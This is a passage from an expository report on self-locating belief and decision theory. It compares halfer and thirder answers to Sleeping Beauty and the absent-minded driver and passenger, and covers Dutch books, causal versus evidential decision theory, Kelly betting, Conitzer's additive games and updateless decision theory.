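Aumann and colleagues used a fair ticket price to check that the passenger should give X a probability of 2/3, and so C a probability of 1/3. Soon afterwards, philosophers began to debate whether a price can settle a question about belief, prompted by a problem already present in the passenger example.

### Sleeping Beauty and the Reflection Principle

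The sleeper in Halpern's betting example wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and forgets each waking. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, asks how probable she should think heads is when she first wakes. *Halfers* answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because over many experiments only a third of wakings follow heads.

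The experimenters need the coin only to decide whether to wake Sleeping Beauty a second time, so they can toss it after the first waking. Heads then corresponds to the car exiting at X, and tails to the car continuing to Y. The passenger's probability for A falls from 1/2 to 1/3 at an intersection, just as a thirder's probability for heads does on waking.

Elga cites the passenger note in his first footnote and observes that its lottery method, adapted to Sleeping Beauty, gives 1/3. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the coin lands heads. Over two experiments, one with heads and one with tails, she buys three tickets and wins $100 once, so the fair price is $33⅓.

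Elga argues for 1/3 without using bets. If Sleeping Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, the coin would not have been tossed yet, so "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" are equally probable. All three possibilities therefore have probability 1/3. Halpern questions the second step, because the probability of heads given that it is Monday need not equal the probability of heads after she is told that it is Monday. An experiment in which somebody may tell her the day is a different experiment.

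If Elga is right, the case refutes a version of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*. In this version, a person who is certain that she will give a claim probability *x* tomorrow, without getting new information or suffering any mental mishap in between, should give it *x* today. Sleeping Beauty is certain on Sunday that she will give heads 1/3 on Monday, and the drug does not act until after the first waking. Yet on Sunday she should give heads 1/2. Elga's explanation is that the day becomes relevant to her opinion about the coin only once she no longer knows which day it is.

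A passenger who obeyed the principle by adopting at START the probability of 1/3 he foresees having at X would buy the ticket at START for $30 and lose $5 on average. The note's second example, in which his probability for C rises from 1/3 to 1/2, is not a counterexample to Elga's version of Reflection, because he gets real information at the bridge and has forgotten something in the tunnel.

Halpern attributes the problem more to the lack of a clock than to forgetting. He describes an agent who forgets nothing but does not notice time passing, and who faces the same problem as Sleeping Beauty. A clock would also change the passenger's second example. Suppose the car can reach the bridge only at one o'clock and the tunnel only at two. At one o'clock, the passenger gives C a probability of 1/2 on the two routes with a bridge and 0 on the other. The average is 1/3, his probability at START.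 The same holds at two o'clock, even if he has forgotten the bridge. He can still be sure that his probability will reach 1/2 at some point, but he cannot name a time when it is sure to be 1/2. Spohn (2025), in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, likewise argues that the driver's puzzle arises from alternatives that he cannot tell apart and can pick out only by words such as "here" and "now".

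### Keeping the starting probability

A halfer in the car would use the Z-consistent rule, which leaves A at 1/2 and B and C at 1/4 each when he arrives at an intersection. Splitting the probabilities of B and C equally between their two intersections gives X a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8, or 3/4.

If he then sees a sign marked "X", the usual rule for learning from evidence lowers his probability for C to 1/6, because trips that end at C account for only 1/8 out of that 3/4. But the car still has to pass two exits, each with probability 1/2, so its chance of reaching C is 1/4. *Double halfers* avoid the drop by applying the Z-consistent rule afresh once the sign has removed the doubt. Every trip goes through X, so their probability for C stays at 1/4, but they no longer revise their beliefs by the usual rule.

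Piccione and Rubinstein found a different weakness, in a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. At each waking, someone offers her a bet in which she wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer expects to gain five cents, so she accepts. But she accepts twice when the coin lands tails, so she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'", though it is not a strict one because she still gains when the coin lands heads.

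Christopher Hitchcock closed that gap with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) restates it. On Sunday, a halfer accepts a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking, she accepts a bet that wins slightly more than $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She ends up about $5 poorer whichever way the coin lands. A thirder would refuse the waking bets.

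The halfer can reply that Sleeping Beauty should have noticed that if the coin landed tails, saying yes once means saying yes twice. Whether she may reason this way depends on a dispute between two theories of rational choice. An agent who follows *causal decision theory* weighs what her act brings about, while one who follows *evidential decision theory* weighs what she should expect if she performs it, including what the act indicates about her other choices. Buying a ticket now does not cause Sleeping Beauty to buy one on another day, but it is excellent evidence that she does.

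Schwarz relied on such a link in his 2008 draft to argue that the driver's paradox does not arise for halfers. If the driver continues with probability 2/3, the Z-consistent rule puts him at X with probability 2/3. Schwarz then has him assign a probability of only 1/2 to continuing from X, the same kind of adjustment that produced the 1/6 above. With both changes, the chances of reaching A, B and C are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9, the same as in the bar. The trip is still worth 4/3, and continuing with probability 2/3 is still the best rule.

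This works only if the driver assumes that he uses the same rule at both intersections. If he instead holds his choice at the other intersection fixed, then given the halfer's beliefs he should continue for certain. In the draft, Schwarz tentatively suggested that causal decision theorists should also let the two choices vary together. He later found, in *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), that all four combinations of halfing or thirding with evidential or causal decision theory lead to different solutions for the driver.

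In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says that the right belief depends on whether rationality requires later beliefs to fit earlier ones. If it does, he thinks halfing is the most plausible view, and if it does not, thirding follows. For the passenger, the question is whether the 1/4 he assigned at START should still constrain his beliefs once he has lost his place. Even a halfer has to accept some change in belief, however, because the rise from 1/3 to 1/2 in the note's second example does not depend on the frequency rule.

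### Four limits for one ticket

The passenger has two possible beliefs about C and two ways of counting what he buys, which gives four candidates for the most he should pay at an intersection. The comparison is new to this report, but it uses only the road and the $100 prize from the note.

| Belief at an intersection | Counting only the present ticket | Counting every ticket the same decision buys |
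|---|---|---|
| Frequency rule: C has probability 1/3 | $33⅓ | $40 |
| Z-consistent rule: C has probability 1/4 | $25 | $33⅓ |

The left-hand column is the probability of C times $100. For the right-hand column, the passenger has to allow for a second ticket on trips to B and C. Under the frequency rule, those trips have a combined probability of 2/3, so he expects to hold 5/3 tickets and collect $66⅔, or $40 a ticket. Under the Z-consistent rule, he expects to hold 3/2 tickets and collect $50, or $33⅓ a ticket.

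Over a whole trip, always buying breaks even at $33⅓ a ticket, so either of the other two limits can leave him worse off. If tickets sell for $36, a passenger with a limit of $40 buys them all and loses $4 a trip. If they sell for $30, a passenger with a limit of $25 refuses them and misses a gain of $5 a trip. The passenger with the $40 limit counts the long trips twice, once in his belief and again in the number of tickets, while the one with the $25 limit leaves out the second ticket.

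Two opposite views about belief therefore lead to the same correct price. An observer who saw that the passenger would pay at most $33⅓ could not tell whether he gave C a probability of 1/3 or 1/4. Tewolde and colleagues use the same pairings in their general analysis, with generalised forms of thirding for causal theory and double halving for evidential theory.

The tie breaks in some other problems. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) uses a three-sided coin to argue against the evidential halfer. "De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself and one's place in the world. One result of the toss leads to one kind of waking, another to a different kind, and the third to both. The bridge and the tunnel have the same structure if C is the place reached through both.

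Suppose tickets at the bridge and in the tunnel cost $60. At the bridge the passenger gives C a probability of 1/2, whichever rule he uses. If he counts only the present ticket, it is worth $50 and he refuses. But if he treats buying here as evidence that he also buys in the tunnel, he expects an average gain of $10, because he would lose $60 on one route and gain $80 on the other. He buys, and by the same reasoning he buys in the tunnel. Over three trips, one on each route, he loses $60 twice and gains $80 once, for a net loss of $40. An evidential theorist can avoid this loss by counting only choices made in the same information set. He then needs a reason to ignore the tunnel, where his situation is just like the one at the bridge.

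### When betting is a fair test

Conitzer also proves a general result in favour of thirding. He calls a game *additive* if the person's acts do not change which situations arise or what she knows in them, and if her total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each act. The passenger's tickets meet both conditions. In every additive game, a thirder who follows causal decision theory gets the highest expected total, as judged from the start, but a halfer who follows it sometimes does not.

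In the proof, judging a plan from the start means weighting each waking in proportion to the probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder's probabilities on waking are proportional to these weights, so the act that looks best to her is the one that adds most to the plan's value. A halfer first divides each result's probability by the number of wakings it produces, so she gives too little weight to wakings in long runs.

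Outside additive games, winnings are a poor guide to belief. In one of Conitzer's examples, which has no coin, Sleeping Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on the other two days. If that button is Left, pressing Right today raises her total from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right today raises her total from nothing to $100. A causal theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned $200.

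Nobody disputes what she should believe here, since each day has a probability of 1/3. Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 99% she plays the game just described, and otherwise she gets $100 for each press of Left. If she got the two probabilities backwards, her belief would be plainly wrong, but she would press Left and earn more on average.

Restricting the test to additive games removes this difficulty, but Conitzer does not think it settles the matter. A halfer can say that once Sleeping Beauty is awake, she should maximise her expected payoff given her present beliefs, whether or not that choice would also have seemed best on Sunday. Conitzer considers paying her in chocolate at each waking, assuming she cares only about the present moment. Her actions would then closely match her beliefs, but he doubts we could learn much more from such a restricted case than from asking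 her for a probability.

Abramowitz objects to a different assumption, that a rational bettor maximises expected winnings. If Sleeping Beauty could bet on tails at even odds at each waking, maximising expected winnings would lead her to stake everything she had, and she would certainly go bankrupt in a long series of experiments. Abramowitz has her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead, which is known as the Kelly criterion. If she stakes a fraction *b* at each waking, one experiment with heads and one with tails multiply her wealth by (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)², which is highest when *b* is 1/3. She arrives at the same stake on waking if she gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she accepts only bets that raise her growth rate, she is safe from Dutch books as a thirder but not as a halfer.

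The passenger's $30 ticket gives a similar result if each bet settles before the next and he never learns how much he has. With C at 1/3, he should stake 1/21 of his wealth at each intersection under the growth rule, which is also the best fraction for the whole trip. With C at 1/4, he would stake nothing. So the case for 1/3 does not depend on the note's assumption that every dollar matters equally, but it still depends on letting him bet at each visit and on judging each bet separately. A halfer can object to both.

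### Choosing without a location

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) leaves the passenger's location out of the decision. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* explains that the agent chooses the act, or the probabilities of acting, with the highest expected payoff, calculated without conditioning on where he finds himself. At an intersection, the driver therefore maximises 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did in the bar, and continues with probability 2/3.

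The main reason to prefer UDT on the driver's road is that it is simpler. The driver needs no probability for X and no assumption about the other intersection, because he can follow the best plan after remembering it or working it out again. He also avoids the cases where action-optimality approves several rules or none.

The driver gains from using UDT on a road with different payoffs. Suppose A pays 1, B pays 0 and C pays 2. Always continuing brings 2. But always exiting is action-optimal, because a driver who expects to exit at the next intersection would end up at B with nothing if he continued now. UDT rules out always exiting because that policy is worth only 1.

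UDT and action-optimality are still closely related. Followers of UDT have restated Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem for agents without memory, who respond only to what they observe at the moment. A causal theorist using the frequency rule would have no reason to leave any policy that UDT selects.

The passenger can tell START from the intersections, so his policy needs one answer for START and one for all the intersections. This application of UDT is the report's own, but it uses only the note's calculations. At $30 a ticket, never buying and buying everywhere are each worth $0 a trip, buying only at START is worth −$5, and buying only at intersections is worth +$5. Under UDT, he should therefore refuse at START and buy at the intersections, which is also what Aumann and colleagues recommend.

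He reaches this answer while keeping the probability of C at 1/4 throughout. The two decisions differ because he buys one ticket on every trip if he says yes at START, but two on every trip to C if he says yes at intersections.

In the variant where C pays only one prize and the passenger cannot randomise, the plan and the action conflict, and UDT recommends the plan, which is never to buy.

Ignoring one's present position is easy to accept in these cases because the passenger has learned nothing on the way to X. It is harder to accept in a *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and, on tails, asks the agent for $100. On heads, it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it expected the agent to hand over the $100 on tails. Under UDT, the agent pays even after seeing tails, because paying is part of the best policy. Someone can follow the best plan as the passenger,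 who has no such evidence to set aside, and still refuse to pay the predictor.

Some people who accept UDT's advice for the driver have still complained that it does not use the probability of being at X, and so leaves that probability unexplained. Similarly, the passenger can wonder how likely he is to reach C when nobody is selling tickets, and UDT does not answer that question. It does determine what number he should state if errors are penalized. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between his number and the outcome, which is 1 if he reaches C and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to state 1/3 if the penalty applies at every intersection, and 1/4 if it applies once a trip.

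A more radical reply is that "I am at X" has no probability, because on a trip to B or C the passenger is at X and later at Y, so the statement is not simply true or false of the trip. On this view only the destination has a probability, and C stays at 1/4. But the passenger can point at the intersection in front of him and ask which one it is, and he could learn the answer from a sign.
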